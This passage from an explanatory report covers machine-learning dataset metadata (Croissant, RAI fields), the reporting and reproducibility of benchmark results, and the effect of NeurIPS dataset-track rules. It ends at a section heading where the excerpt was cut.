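All these figures are counts of files, many of which no person has ever edited. Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML and Harvard Dataverse generate a Croissant file from the uploaded data, so most of the growth comes from a few websites' decisions. NeurIPS warns authors that these platforms fill in only the core fields and that they must add the RAI fields themselves. Software can determine from a table that a column contains whole numbers, but not who collected the data or whom it leaves out.

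Even the core fields can be incomplete. At a week-long event in November 2024, Bolleman, Castro and colleagues collected Croissant files for life-science datasets from OpenML, Hugging Face and Kaggle and queried them for missing properties. *Assessment of metadata descriptors of AI-ready datasets* reports that the format was used inconsistently and that some files lacked mandatory properties. These results are preliminary and don't include rates, and the format was less than a year old at the time. Authors who submitted datasets to NeurIPS in 2025 still reported that automatic generation of Croissant files sometimes failed for complex data.

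### Croissant Baker: metadata from the data files

Automatic generation on these websites also requires uploading the data, which hospitals and companies often can't do. *Croissant Baker* (Al Attrach, Fani and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that generates the Croissant file on the data owner's computer. The program lists the files, computes their checksums, and uses a separate reader for each format to extract column names, data types, image sizes and similar details. It then assembles the Croissant file and validates it. This took 32 seconds on a laptop for a 3.67 GB hospital database of 366 files.

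The separate readers matter because scientific data often has a structure that a list of files doesn't show. For example, one collection of 71 heart recordings is stored as 213 files, because each recording has a header, a signal and an annotation file. Croissant Baker recovered the 71 recordings, along with the sampling rate and signal names.

Al Attrach and colleagues also uploaded this collection and six other datasets to Hugging Face and Kaggle. Hugging Face generated no RecordSets for five of the seven, and Kaggle generated none for three. Kaggle classified some patient numbers as text, and some columns of minutes since admission as dates. But Al Attrach and colleagues developed a rival tool, Croissant Baker, and chose the datasets, which were all medical or scientific. Both platforms probably handle ordinary tables and photographs better. In one dataset, Kaggle also recognised web addresses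 that Croissant Baker missed.

The tool's output matched reference metadata in 97–100% of comparisons. On 25 datasets from NeurIPS 2025, it produced a valid file for 24 and failed on one in an unsupported format. Its files were compared with the dataset authors' Croissant files, and the data types matched for 97.9% of the 235 fields that appeared in both. All 25 datasets came from Hugging Face, whose software probably generated many of the authors' files, so the test partly compares one program with another. In a larger test on 55 genetics datasets with metadata from their producers, the tool found all 819 fields and matched the type of 97.4%. For the rest, the producers had declared columns of whole numbers as decimals.

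However, Croissant Baker can't infer how a dataset's tables relate to one another. It also can't infer the dataset's description, licence or creators, so the user has to supply these, along with any RAI fields.

### CroissantMiner: metadata from papers

Much of the missing information is in the papers that introduce datasets. Arda and colleagues tested whether AI models can extract it. Their benchmark, CroissantMiner, covers 30 fields (10 core fields and the 20 RAI fields) across 602 papers, mostly on heavily downloaded Hugging Face datasets. Claude Sonnet 4.5 drafted an answer for every field of every paper. For 102 papers, 22 annotators then checked the drafts, with at least three judging each answer. The other 500 papers have only the model's answers.

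On average, the papers documented 19.2 of the 30 fields, or 64%. Coverage varied greatly between fields, as these figures from the 102 checked papers show.

| Field | Papers that document it (%) |
|---|---|
| Intended uses | 100 |
| Limitations | 95 |
| Biases | 74 |
| Annotators' demographics | 43 |
| Personal or sensitive information | 30 |
| Collection period | 26 |
| Licence | 24 |
| Treatment of missing values by imputation | 4 |

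A field may be blank because it doesn't apply or because the information is elsewhere. A set of photographs has no missing values to impute, and the licence is often on the dataset's web page instead of in the paper. The checked papers averaged 21.7 documented fields and the unchecked ones 18.7, but part of that gap comes from the checking. The annotators recorded for every checked paper whether the dataset was still being updated, while the unchecked drafts answered this for only 8% of papers. This question accounts for almost a third of the gap.

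The researchers then compared 24 extraction systems on 88 of the checked papers. Systems lost marks for wrong answers, for leaving out information the paper documents, and for filling in information it doesn't document. The table compares five designs, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

| Design | Method | Overall score | Documented RAI answers left blank (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
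| Single reading | One request covers the whole paper and all 30 fields | 0.709 | 2.4 |
| ReAct | An agent decides at each step what to read, search or look up | 0.652 | 13.4 |
| Parallel Specialists | Five requests each read the whole paper for one group of fields | 0.647 | 10.9 |
| Triage + Critique | The system plans, extracts, fills gaps and verifies quotations | 0.624 | 14.8 |
| Locator-Extractor | The system selects passages, then extracts from those alone | 0.566 | 12.9 |

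The single reading also beat all four multi-step designs with both GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, though with Gemini its lead over ReAct was only 0.008. The multi-step designs cost between 1.2 and 7.8 times as much.

Splitting up the work seems to lose information. In 5 of 13 sampled cases where Parallel Specialists left a documented field blank, another specialist had found the answer and put it under a different field. Triage + Critique left fields blank because its instructions were to answer only if the paper discussed the matter explicitly, and because it deleted long answers when it couldn't find the supporting quotation.

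The scoring was also somewhat unfair to three of the four multi-step designs, which could look up details such as the licence on other websites. The answer key contains only what the paper states, so a correct licence from Hugging Face counted as an error if the paper didn't mention it. This can't explain the whole gap, because Parallel Specialists used only the paper and still did worse, and all four designs lost more on the RAI fields than on the core fields.

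### Why the long RAI fields are hardest

A paper usually states a dataset's name in one place, but the information for a single RAI field may be scattered. The number of people who labelled each item might be in the methods section, how often they agreed in an appendix, and the fact that they were all students in the limitations. A system has to find all three facts and recognise that they belong together. When annotators found fault with Claude's drafts, 43% of the faults were incomplete answers, 19.5% were answers from the wrong section, and only 9.7% were inventions.

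People find these fields hard too. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, annotators' agreement was 0.96 on whether a dataset was still being updated but 0.45 on the analysis of its annotations. Vague definitions are part of the problem, and they also affect at least one core field. Agreement on the "publisher" was slightly below zero, because some annotators took it to mean the website that hosts the data, others the conference and others the authors' employer.

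The best system scored 0.752 on core fields and 0.687 on RAI fields, but Claude Opus 4.7 did better on the RAI fields. These scores don't show exactly how much harder the RAI fields are, because the two sets were marked differently. Core fields required exact matches or similar wording, while an AI judge marked the RAI fields and gave half marks for partly correct answers. The judge agreed with people on 71.5% of 200 answers, and most of its errors were too generous.

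### Valid files with false or empty statements

The NeurIPS validator checks whether a file is valid JSON, follows the Croissant schema, contains the required RAI fields and yields records in a reasonable time. It doesn't check whether the RAI entries are accurate, so the bird team could write "none known" under biases and still pass.

Errors in the structural fields are often found when someone uses the Croissant file. Al Attrach and colleagues removed a file from one dataset, renamed part of a recording and changed the name of a column, and validation caught all three changes. The first example in the Croissant specification gives a 32-digit checksum of a type that always has 64 digits. A program that downloaded the data file and compared checksums would detect the mismatch immediately. A false statement about biases or consent causes no such error, so it can stay in the Croissant file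 for years.

Software could catch some contradictions, such as when a dataset is marked as containing no synthetic data but an image generator is listed under provenance. But someone who knows the dataset has to check the answers in most RAI fields. Arda and colleagues recommend that models draft the metadata and authors review it, explicitly approving the fields on which annotators agreed least.

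Their own experiment suggests that reviewers may rely too much on the draft. New annotators checked ten of the papers starting from GPT-5.4's drafts instead of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. GPT-5.4's score on those papers rose from 0.673 to 0.930 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 0.824 to 0.634, so the answers people approved depended heavily on which model had written the draft. Authors know their own data better than these annotators, but may also have less patience for checking 30 fields.

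## How should benchmark results be reported?

A benchmark score should be reported with enough detail for someone else to repeat the run, including the exact model, questions, prompt, settings, number of attempts, any tools and the scoring rule. Two honest testers who make different choices about these can get scores 20 points apart for the same model. Public records rarely state all these details. In a 2026 audit, 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting, although part of the missing information is due to how the audited records were compiled.

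### How two honest testers get different scores

Suppose a benchmark has 500 mathematics problems, 100 of them with diagrams. An independent laboratory tells a model to give only the answer, tries each problem once and accepts only responses that match the answer key character for character. The model scores 70%, but its developer publishes a score of 92%. The table starts with the laboratory's run and changes one choice at a time until the run matches the developer's.

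| Change | Correct answers | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (the laboratory's run) | 350 of 500 | 70 |
| Scoring rule: accept equivalent answers, such as 0.5 for 1/2 | 365 of 500 | 73 |
| Prompt: let the model reason before it answers | 400 of 500 | 80 |
| Sampling: lower the temperature, which makes the choice of words less random | 405 of 500 | 81 |
| Tools: provide a calculator | 415 of 500 | 83 |
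| Attempts: take the most common answer of five | 430 of 500 | 86 |
| Subset: leave out the problems with diagrams | 368 of 400 | 92 |

The laboratory measured how the model does on the whole test under strict conditions, and the developer measured how well it can do on text with some help. Neither cheated, and the scores are misleading only if someone compares this model's 92% with a rival's score from a run like the laboratory's.

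A score based on five attempts per problem depends on how the attempts are combined. If the score is the average over attempts, a problem that the model gets right 40% of the time contributes 0.4 of a point on average. If one success in five is enough, the model has a 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%, chance of earning the point. If at least three of the five must be right, the chance is 32%.

Real gaps can be as large as the invented one. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites MMLU scores of 63.7 and 48.8 for the same model, LLaMA 65B. The testers had used different harnesses, the programs that send questions to a model and score its answers. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for GPT-5 on the mathematics test MATH-500 that range from 84.7% to 98.9%. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the model QwQ-32B had scores of 76.4%, 70.4% and 12.0% from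 three different sources. Guessing gives about 10%, so the lowest score probably reflects a different format or scale rather than the model's ability.

A standard metric can be calculated in more than one way. To calculate perplexity, for example, a program divides a model's total error in predicting a text by the text's length, then takes the exponential of the result. Some programs measure length in tokens and others in words. Batzner and colleagues calculated both versions for two models on the same text. Llama-2-7B scored 5.47 and OPT-6.7B scored 10.86 by token, where lower is better. The scores by word were 8.79 and 12.29. Llama's perplexity was about 50% lower than OPT's by token but only 28% lower by word.

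### What a reader needs to repeat a run

A full record would include:

- the exact version of the model, and the company or software that ran it;
- the version of the benchmark and the questions used;
- the full prompt, with any worked examples;
- the temperature and other sampling settings, and the random seed;
- the limits on reasoning and on the length of the answer;
- the number of attempts and how the tester combined them;
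- any tools, and for an agent the scaffold, which is the program that lets a model plan and act;
- the harness and its version;
- the scoring rule, including the instructions for any AI judge.

An agent's scaffold affects its cost as well as its accuracy. In CORE-Bench Hard results that Batzner and colleagues collected, the Claude Code scaffold was cheaper than CORE-Agent with both Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5. It was more accurate than CORE-Agent with one model and less accurate with the other.

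Readers also need context to interpret the score. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the AAIMES Network, an international network of public bodies that test AI, asks evaluators to state the test's purpose and limitations, their relationship with the developer, and a confidence interval.

Even a detailed recipe may not reproduce a benchmark result. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 of HELM's benchmarks and compared each question's score with HELM's. On one test of facts, about 92% of the scores agreed, which is consistent with random sampling. On a reasoning test, HELM's responses from the model Pythia were empty and scored zero, while the new run produced text and scored low. On a third test, the same recipe selected different questions because the data-processing software had changed the order of the rows. The comparison found these problems only because HELM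 had published its results for each question.

### Six proposals and what they describe

Researchers have proposed many standard forms, which differ mainly in what they describe. BetterBench (2024) assesses benchmarks against a set of best practices. *BenchmarkCards* (Sokol, Daly and colleagues, 2024) proposes a standard description of a benchmark's aims, methods, data sources and limitations. Every Eval Ever records single runs. *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) uses 27 questions to document how an evaluation works, including who or what judges the answers. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) summarises one model's results across many tests. Evaluation Cards (June 2026), which is separate from *EvalCards*, combines benchmark descriptions, run records and facts about models.

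The table shows what each might contain if the bird team's test set became a public benchmark.

| Proposal | What it describes | Example for the bird test |
|---|---|---|
| BetterBench | The quality of a benchmark | Which best practices the team followed |
| BenchmarkCards | A benchmark | Ten garden species, mostly in early spring |
| Every Eval Ever | One run | Model A, 1,000 photographs, temperature 0, accuracy 80% |
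| Eval Factsheets | An evaluation's method | Volunteers supplied the labels; a program checks for an exact match |
| EvalCards | One model's evaluations | Model A's score on birds beside its scores on other tests |
| Evaluation Cards | All the available evidence | Model A's 80% beside another laboratory's 74%, with a note that neither stated its prompt |

Every Eval Ever stores each run in one structured file, with an optional second file for individual answers. The first file records who ran the test, which model they used, the settings and the results. It also records whether higher scores are better, since 0.31 would be a good score on many toxicity tests but a poor one on a coding test. Converters turn the logs of three common harnesses into this format. If two sources conflict, the collection keeps both records. By May 2026 it held more than 200,000 results.

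The format accepts incomplete records because a stricter one would exclude most existing results. Batzner and colleagues weighted the collection's 31 source formats equally and found that, on average, 100% of records included the model's name but only 23% included the temperature.

Dhar and colleagues filled in cards from developers' published reports, which makes gaps easy to see. Their card for Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Base lists 63 languages and 11 tests of ability, but it has no metric for six of those tests and no safety results. The card for OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, from the Allen Institute for AI, gives a score and a prompting method for each test of ability but has no independent risk assessment.

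### Tracing one score through Evaluation Cards

Reuel and colleagues reviewed 52 papers on evaluation and interviewed people who run evaluations or use them in policy. They then built a website that combines run records from Every Eval Ever with benchmark descriptions from a program that uses AI to write BenchmarkCards. The site places each score on a path with up to five levels. The paper's example is the claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH.

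| Level | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Family | A group of related benchmarks | MATH |
| Composite | A collection that presents several benchmarks together | Artificial Analysis |
| Benchmark | One test with its own data and scoring method | MATH-500 |
| Split | A part of the benchmark | Advanced mathematics |
| Metric | The scoring rule | Accuracy |

The path shows that the score comes from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and is for MATH-500 rather than the full MATH benchmark, but it doesn't specify the model's settings. Elsewhere, the paper gives GPT-5's Artificial Analysis score on MATH-500 as 98.9% instead of 99.4%, perhaps because the two runs allowed different amounts of reasoning.

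To build these paths, software has to recognise when different names refer to the same thing. One record from HELM contains six scores for GPT-4o. The site files five under their own benchmarks and marks the sixth, their mean, as a summary so that it doesn't count as another test. Reuel and colleagues checked 200 matches each for models, metrics and benchmarks by hand, and found that 98.3% of the model matches, 86.7% of the metric matches and 77.4% of the benchmark matches were correct. Benchmarks are hard even for people to classify. The paper treats MMLU-Pro as a benchmark, while the *Quickstart* guide from the EvalEval Coalition, the group behind the site, treats it as a composite.

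### The four signals

The site attaches four signals to the scores:

- **Reproducibility** shows whether the record contains the basic settings. In the June paper these were the temperature and the maximum length of the answer. Tests of agents also needed the harness, the plan and the limits on the run.
- **Completeness** is the average over 28 fields that describe a benchmark and its results. An empty field counts as 0 and a full one as 1. A field with two of its four parts filled in counts as 0.5.
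- **Provenance** shows whether the developer or someone else reported the score, whether several parties did, and which risks the benchmark relates to.
- **Comparability** is a warning that appears if the highest and lowest scores for the same model, benchmark and metric differ by more than 5% of the metric's range.

The 5% threshold does not depend on the size of the test. On a 30-question test, two different answers move the score by 6.7 points and trigger the warning. On a 10,000-question test, a four-point gap would not trigger it, although it is far too large to dismiss as chance.

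None of the signals measures the quality of the test. A benchmark can have a full description and still have weak construct validity. Reuel and colleagues worry that developers will present high completeness as proof of a good evaluation, so the site gives no grades.

### What the June 2026 audit found

The audit covered 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. The paper gives 101,843 results in its abstract and 101,955 in its main text. *Quickstart* also gives 101,955 results, but lists 632 benchmarks. These differences are too small to affect the findings.

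Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark path and metric (not individual results), 48,698, or 96.5%, lacked at least one required setting. The maximum length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%, so at least 89.5% lacked both. Both the developer and an outsider reported on 180 pairs of model and benchmark. For these pairs, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, and the outsiders' contained 16.6% of them on average.

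Someone who relies on a record with a blank field cannot repeat the run exactly. But the tester may still have recorded and published the setting, in a paper or log that the collection did not fully import. One of the paper's own examples lists HELM's version as "unknown", although HELM publishes its runs in detail. A rate of exactly zero for developers may also be partly due to how the collection obtained their scores. *Quickstart* goes too far when it calls every missing detail "a claim deliberately not made". Checking a random sample of blank fields against the original sources would show how many of the settings are unpublished.

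A few large sources also strongly influence such figures. In Every Eval Ever, the service that ran the model is unknown in 98% of all rows, but the average falls to 73% if each of the 31 formats counts equally. Better records from a few big leaderboards could therefore improve the overall rate quickly, even if most testers changed nothing.

The median completeness of 10.7%, or three filled fields out of 28, mostly reflects how many benchmarks had no matching description from the AI program in the system. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one. Among the benchmarks used to test GPT-5, those with a description scored 93% and the rest 11%. If the program described another 107 benchmarks equally well, more than half would have a description and the median would rise to around 90%, even if benchmark makers published nothing more.

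The third headline figure is that 98.2% of 49,865 model-benchmark pairs had a score from only one party. That party is usually not the developer. For example, 186 of GPT-5's 213 results came from others. Developers were the only source for 15.1% of results on agent tests, but for 0.8% of results on safety tests. The 98.2% figure is probably somewhat too high, because the collection does not include every published result and a benchmark listed under two names can look like two tests with one source each.

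The paper reports that scores differed by more than the threshold for 7.2% of the roughly 900 pairs with scores from several parties. Among the 181 groups in which organisations reported the same metric, scores differed by that much in 94 (51.9%). The first rate is low, apparently because most of the 900 pairs had no scores on the same metric to compare. The second is more informative, but some of the disagreements may come from wrong matches. One of the paper's examples is "Llama 3.2", with scores of 20.9% and 61.8% on MMLU-Pro. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so the two scores may be for different models.

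The project has since changed its rule for reproducibility. The EvalEval Coalition's *How the four signals are computed* lists eight items: sampling settings, reasoning budget, output length, harness, harness version, handling of long contexts, test set and number of attempts. Some apply only to certain kinds of run. The later front page of the coalition's site, *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, reports that 78% of 134,652 combinations leave out at least one item that applies.

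The fall from 96.5% to 78% doesn't show that reporting improved, because both the rule and the collection changed. The new rule, for example, requires only one of several sampling settings. The site also skips the check for a reasoning budget if a record doesn't specify whether the model used extended reasoning, so a vaguer record can pass more easily.

### What reporting costs, and what testers may withhold

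Developers already have too many forms to fill in. Reuel and colleagues compare their system, Evaluation Cards, with 15 earlier ones, several of which collect the same facts under different wording. They argue that manual checklists duplicate work and that similar documentation has not caught on in the past. Evaluation Cards avoids some of the duplicate work by reusing existing records, but it adds another set of definitions to learn.

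How much work reporting takes depends on the kind of information. An evaluation harness already has the temperature, the length limit and its own version number, so software can export them with little effort. An EvalEval Coalition guide for developers calls the steps it recommends "mostly low-cost". Explaining what a benchmark measures and where it fails takes an expert's time. An AI program can draft the explanation, but the drafts are checked for false statements and not for important omissions.

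Poor reporting is expensive too, because others have to repeat work they could have reused. Batzner and colleagues conservatively estimate that rerunning the evaluations in their collection would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, not counting expensive tests of agents.

Some secrecy about benchmarks is justified. The AAIMES Network recommends withholding a large share of test questions to limit contamination. It also advises against publishing questions about weapons or cyberattacks, or the methods testers used to get around a model's safeguards. Testers can instead describe how they made and checked the questions, publish harmless examples, and share the sensitive details with the developer or a trusted public body.

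These reasons seldom apply to ordinary settings such as the temperature, the number of attempts or the length limit, because publishing them reveals no test answers and helps no attacker. A company may want to hide the scaffold or prompt behind its best score so that rivals can't copy them. It can still say that it used a private scaffold and publish a second score from a standard setup, so that readers can compare its model with others.

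## Have conference rules improved the way datasets are published?

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has had a separate track for datasets since 2021 and has tightened its rules several times. Studies of the first three years found no sign that documentation was improving. In 2025 NeurIPS began requiring proper hosting and machine-readable metadata, and most accepted datasets that year were hosted on a few well-known platforms. There is no evidence yet on whether the data became more accurate, the descriptions more honest or later users more careful.

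### How the rules grew

NeurIPS created the Datasets and Benchmarks track for work that often didn't fit into ordinary papers on algorithms. According to Bhardwaj and colleagues, another aim was to stop researchers from using datasets as benchmarks for purposes they were never designed for. Submissions to the track rose from 484 in 2021 to 1,995 in 2025.

| Year | What the track added |
|---|---|
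| 2021 | Documentation, a web address for the data, and details of licensing, hosting and maintenance |
| 2022–2023 | Widely used file formats, long-term preservation, metadata and persistent identifiers |
| 2025 | Hosting on a lasting public repository, and a Croissant file |
| 2026 | Eight RAI and provenance entries in the Croissant file, and a new name, Evaluations and Datasets |

NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025) explains that the chairs wanted the 2025 changes to keep datasets available after publication and make them easier for reviewers to open and compare. A standard format also let software produce a checklist and a short summary of each dataset for the reviewers.

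Few authors filled in the RAI fields while they were voluntary, and in 2026 NeurIPS made some of them compulsory. It also renamed the track that year, explaining that researchers often disagree about models only because they tested them differently (NeurIPS, 2026). Researchers who submit a dataset must now state which claims it can support and under what assumptions. A huge collection with no stated purpose may fall outside the track's scope. NeurIPS also welcomes papers on why an existing benchmark fails, even if they introduce no new data.

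NeurIPS may reject a paper without review if its Croissant file is invalid or its data is inaccessible, and missing RAI entries can also be grounds for rejection. Authors who don't make their data public by the final deadline may lose their place in the proceedings. For datasets over 4 GB, NeurIPS asks for a small sample so that reviewers can look at the data without downloading all of it.

### No visible progress from 2021 to 2023

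Bhardwaj and colleagues scored 60 datasets from the track on 18 criteria, which cover purpose, ethics, data collection and processing, data quality, and the FAIR principles. Each criterion has a minimum standard, which a dataset passes or fails, and a higher standard of excellence. The researchers developed and tested the criteria on the first 30 datasets. They compared years using only the other 30, ten from each year, with two reviewers for each dataset.

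The median dataset passed 78% of the minimum standards in 2021, 67% in 2022 and 61% in 2023. The median share of criteria on which a dataset fully met the higher standard also fell, from 29% to 25% and then 13%. All 30 datasets met the minimum standards for purpose, suitability and reliability, which a paper has to discuss anyway to get published. None came with a figure for the environmental footprint of making the dataset or a statement on how the makers' backgrounds might have shaped it.

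Many researchers would dispute that a good dataset needs such a statement or a carbon estimate. Every dataset failed both criteria, so leaving them out raises the three medians to about 88%, 75% and 69%, but they still decline.

The small sample is a bigger problem. The share of datasets with structured documentation, such as a datasheet, fell from 80% in 2021 to 50% in 2023. With ten datasets a year, that is a drop of three datasets, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude only that they found no evidence of improvement, which fits their data better than a real decline does.

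Wu and colleagues reviewed every dataset paper from 2021 and 2022 and 80 of the 193 from 2023, for a total of 238. They found a datasheet in 48% of the papers from 2021, 62% from 2022 and 53% from 2023. The 2023 figure comes from a sample and has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, so the fall after 2022 may be largely due to chance. The true rates could be higher in all three years, since the researchers looked only at the material submitted with each paper and would have missed a datasheet on the dataset's web page.

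In 57% of the papers, the authors had built on existing datasets or other outside sources, and it was often hard to tell how. They might write that they "collected" the data without explaining whether they had downloaded a finished file or scraped a website, or how they had chosen what to keep. Of the 41 papers that used crowd workers, 13 didn't name the platform that supplied them, which makes it hard to find out about the workers' conditions.

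Wu and colleagues found no licence for 36 papers, or 15%, although a table in the same study gives 30. The licences they did find were in the appendix, in the main text or on the hosting site. The track had asked for licensing details since its first year, so reviewers evidently did not always enforce the requirement.

### Where authors put their data in 2025

In the early years, authors stored datasets on many different websites. The table compares Wu and colleagues' counts with Al Attrach and colleagues' count of all 497 papers accepted in 2025. A dash means the study has no such category or gives no figure.

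| Location | 2021–2023 (% of 238 papers) | 2025 (% of 497 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 8 | 65 |
| Kaggle | 3 | 7 |
| GitHub | 14 | 4 |
| Zenodo | 14 | 1 |
| Personal or laboratory website | 18 | – |
| Google Drive | 13 | – |
| No public address for a dataset | – | 14 |

NeurIPS reports that over 80% of the accepted papers used Hugging Face, Kaggle, Dataverse or OpenML. Al Attrach and colleagues found that the first three account for 74% of all papers, but 87% of those with a public address for a dataset. The organisers therefore probably left papers without such an address out of their calculation. Many of those papers may not have introduced a dataset, since the track also accepts other work, such as new ways of testing models.

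Of the 425 papers with a public address, 423 had a Croissant file that software could retrieve. No comparable figure exists for the early years, because MLCommons published the format only in 2024, but programs can now find descriptions in the same format for almost any dataset from the 2025 track.

Moving to Hugging Face is an improvement for datasets that would otherwise have sat in a Google Drive folder, because Hugging Face keeps a history of changes and a folder usually comes with no metadata. The benefit is less clear for datasets that would have gone to Zenodo, which assigns DOIs automatically and keeps files fixed. (Zenodo's share could be higher than 1%, because some of the 34 papers that Al Attrach and colleagues list under "DOI / other registry" may also be on Zenodo.) Bhardwaj and colleagues had recommended repositories like Zenodo, but NeurIPS did not include it among its preferred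 platforms.

The new rules also don't guarantee that data stays online. When Al Attrach and colleagues drew a trial sample from the 2025 papers, they found that the uploader of one Kaggle dataset had already removed it.

### Missing licences and empty RAI fields

In the first versions of the 2025 Croissant files, the licence was missing in 11.9% of cases, the description in 4.9% and the web address in 3.5%. The licence figure isn't obviously better than the 13% to 15% of papers without a licence in the earlier review, but the two measure different things. Wu and colleagues searched the finished papers, their supplements and the hosting sites, while the 2025 figure counts empty fields in files that authors could still correct. Users now at least know which field to check for a licence, but NeurIPS has not reported how many licences were still missing from the final versions.

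Very few submissions used the RAI fields, though their authors may have discussed the same matters in their papers. Arda and colleagues found that nearly all dataset papers already cover limitations and intended uses, so for these two entries the 2026 rule mostly requires authors to copy or summarise what they have already written. The rule could produce more new information on when the data was collected, which fewer than a quarter of the papers state.

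### What authors and reviewers thought

After the 2025 decisions, NeurIPS surveyed authors and reviewers anonymously. Of the 851 authors who replied, 82% had no trouble with hosting and 16% had difficulties, for example with datasets of a terabyte or more. Most (58%) agreed the new requirements had made reviews fairer or more thorough, 15% saw little effect, and 25% thought review quality still needed to improve. Some in the last group complained about reviewers who relied on AI-generated feedback or valued new methods over practical use.

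Only 155 reviewers replied, about 6% of the 2,680 who worked on the track. Of those who replied, 77% found the datasets easy to access, and about 10% had problems such as broken links or very large files. About 70% found the automatic metadata reports useful, and a similar share thought the checklist had saved them time.

Another 11%, only about 17 people, had judged the data from the paper alone. The real share may well be higher, since reviewers who put little effort into their reviews are probably also less likely to answer a survey about them.

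These answers show that most respondents found the system workable. Easy access wasn't entirely new, though, since Wu and colleagues could already reach the great majority of the older datasets directly, despite the scattered hosting. Authors and reviewers also can't easily tell whether a review caught more errors than it would have under the old rules.

### Are the datasets themselves any better?

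The published results don't measure label accuracy. To measure it, someone would have to recheck a sample of labels from before and after the change, much as Northcutt and colleagues did for ImageNet and other well-known test sets. A Croissant file lets a reviewer load a thousand X-rays in a minute, but it still takes a radiologist to recognise a wrong diagnosis. NeurIPS acknowledges that its reviewers don't cover enough specialised fields.

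The 2025 chairs think reviewers give dataset papers higher scores than methods papers partly because dataset papers are less often "technically incorrect". Errors in a dataset may also be harder to notice. A reviewer can find a flawed proof by reading the paper, but to find 500 wrong labels in a file of 10,000, the reviewer has to open the file and know the right answers.

It is just as hard to tell from the figures whether the documentation is honest, since the validator doesn't check whether the RAI entries are true. Nobody has yet checked whether users of the 2025 datasets read the limitations or respect the licences. Researchers kept using an earlier dataset, DukeMTMC, after its withdrawal, although they could have known about the objections.

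### Why before-and-after figures are not enough

Even the large shift in hosting can't be credited entirely to the rules. Hugging Face grew rapidly over the same years, and more of the track's papers dealt with language models, whose developers commonly use the site, so some authors would have moved there anyway. The rules probably still account for much of the change, since they named four preferred platforms and most authors chose one of them, but the figures don't show how much.

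The track also became more selective, accepting 36% of submissions in 2021, 33% in 2023 and about 25% in both 2024 and 2025. If stronger papers also document their data better, the average accepted dataset would have improved even without new documentation rules. AI researchers had also begun to share code and data more often before conferences introduced reproducibility checklists, so the checklists may not have caused a later rise in sharing.

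Comparing NeurIPS with a conference that didn't change its rules would help show their effect. LREC, a conference on language resources, had not made datasheets or standard metadata compulsory by mid-2025, according to Winata and colleagues. If LREC authors moved to Hugging Face as quickly as NeurIPS authors did, the NeurIPS rules probably made little difference.

An experiment would be more convincing still, and NeurIPS has run experiments on its reviewing before. In 2014 it had two committees judge some of the same papers, and the result implied that a different committee would have accepted only about half of the papers in the programme. The conference could give the metadata reports to a random half of reviewers, plant a few known faults in test submissions, and count how many each group finds.

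### Checklists and checks of the code

Other conferences and journals have similar rules, but mostly for code and experiments. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) gives several examples. NeurIPS has a general checklist on experimental procedures and computing resources. The *Journal of the American Statistical Association* asks which figures and tables the submitted code reproduces, and EuroSys, a conference on computer systems, has authors link each claim to an experiment.

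A checklist records what authors say they did, and authors can write better answers without improving the work. Dong and colleagues cite a test of an AI assistant that compares NeurIPS checklist answers with the paper. The assistant's assessments became more favourable when the testers rewrote the checklist explanations but left the papers unchanged.

Their own system combines a checklist with an attempt to run the code. They used it at the STAI-X 2026 conference, on 36 accepted papers with 133 experimental tables and figures. For each result, authors stated which command reproduces it, how closely the output should match, how long the run takes and what can't be reproduced. An AI agent then tried to reproduce the results and drafted requests to the authors, and people decided which requests to send. Papers with unresolved problems could not appear in the proceedings.

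The agent failed to reproduce 85 of the 133 results. In 68 of these cases it judged that the authors had nothing to fix, because, for example, the data was private or the full experiment would have taken too long. Three of the 48 successful checks still led to a request. In the paper's invented example of such a case, a script runs without trouble but gives errors of 0.64 and 0.36 where the paper being checked has 0.80 and 0.60, which would fit if the script left out a square root.

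The audit raised 20 issues in ten papers, including missing code and mismatches between code and paper. The authors responded to all of them with repairs, extra material or explanations, and the reviewers closed every issue, though some results remained unverified. This is better evidence than a satisfaction survey because it records specific faults and what happened to them. However, when the researchers repeated the audit on the same ten papers with blank checklists, the agent chose different things to inspect and request. Authors who declare many limitations may therefore get fewer requests.

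### Reproducing thousands of papers, or sixteen

In 2026, a much larger effort examined papers from ICML, another leading machine learning conference. Its goal, according to Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, was to have AI coding agents reproduce the main claims of every paper at the conference. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers in 19 days. Automated judges found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one false or contested claim in 23%. They counted 266 papers, or 12%, as fully reproduced.

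The organisers extracted about 16 claims per paper, and a single minor one was enough for a paper to count towards the 51%. The 23% also can't be read as ICML's error rate, because separate teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers and some tests were too small to settle a claim. Dong and colleagues note that the organisers withdrew one accusation after discovering that the reproduction had compared running times in different units.

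The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge has researchers examine a few papers in depth. It began in 2018 and became an official NeurIPS track in 2026. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* invites successful replications as well as failed ones, which matters because journals and conferences often prefer new results. Each study must first pass review at the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*.

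The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (2026) accepted 16 papers, mostly on methods rather than datasets. Two re-examine the same work on interpreting a type of neural network, and two others re-examine the same method for fairer recommendations. Such studies can reveal faults that a quick automated check would miss, but they cover only a tiny fraction of what the field publishes. The challenge gives researchers credit for checking other people's work, which a rule for authors can't do.

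### Does a compulsory form become box-ticking?

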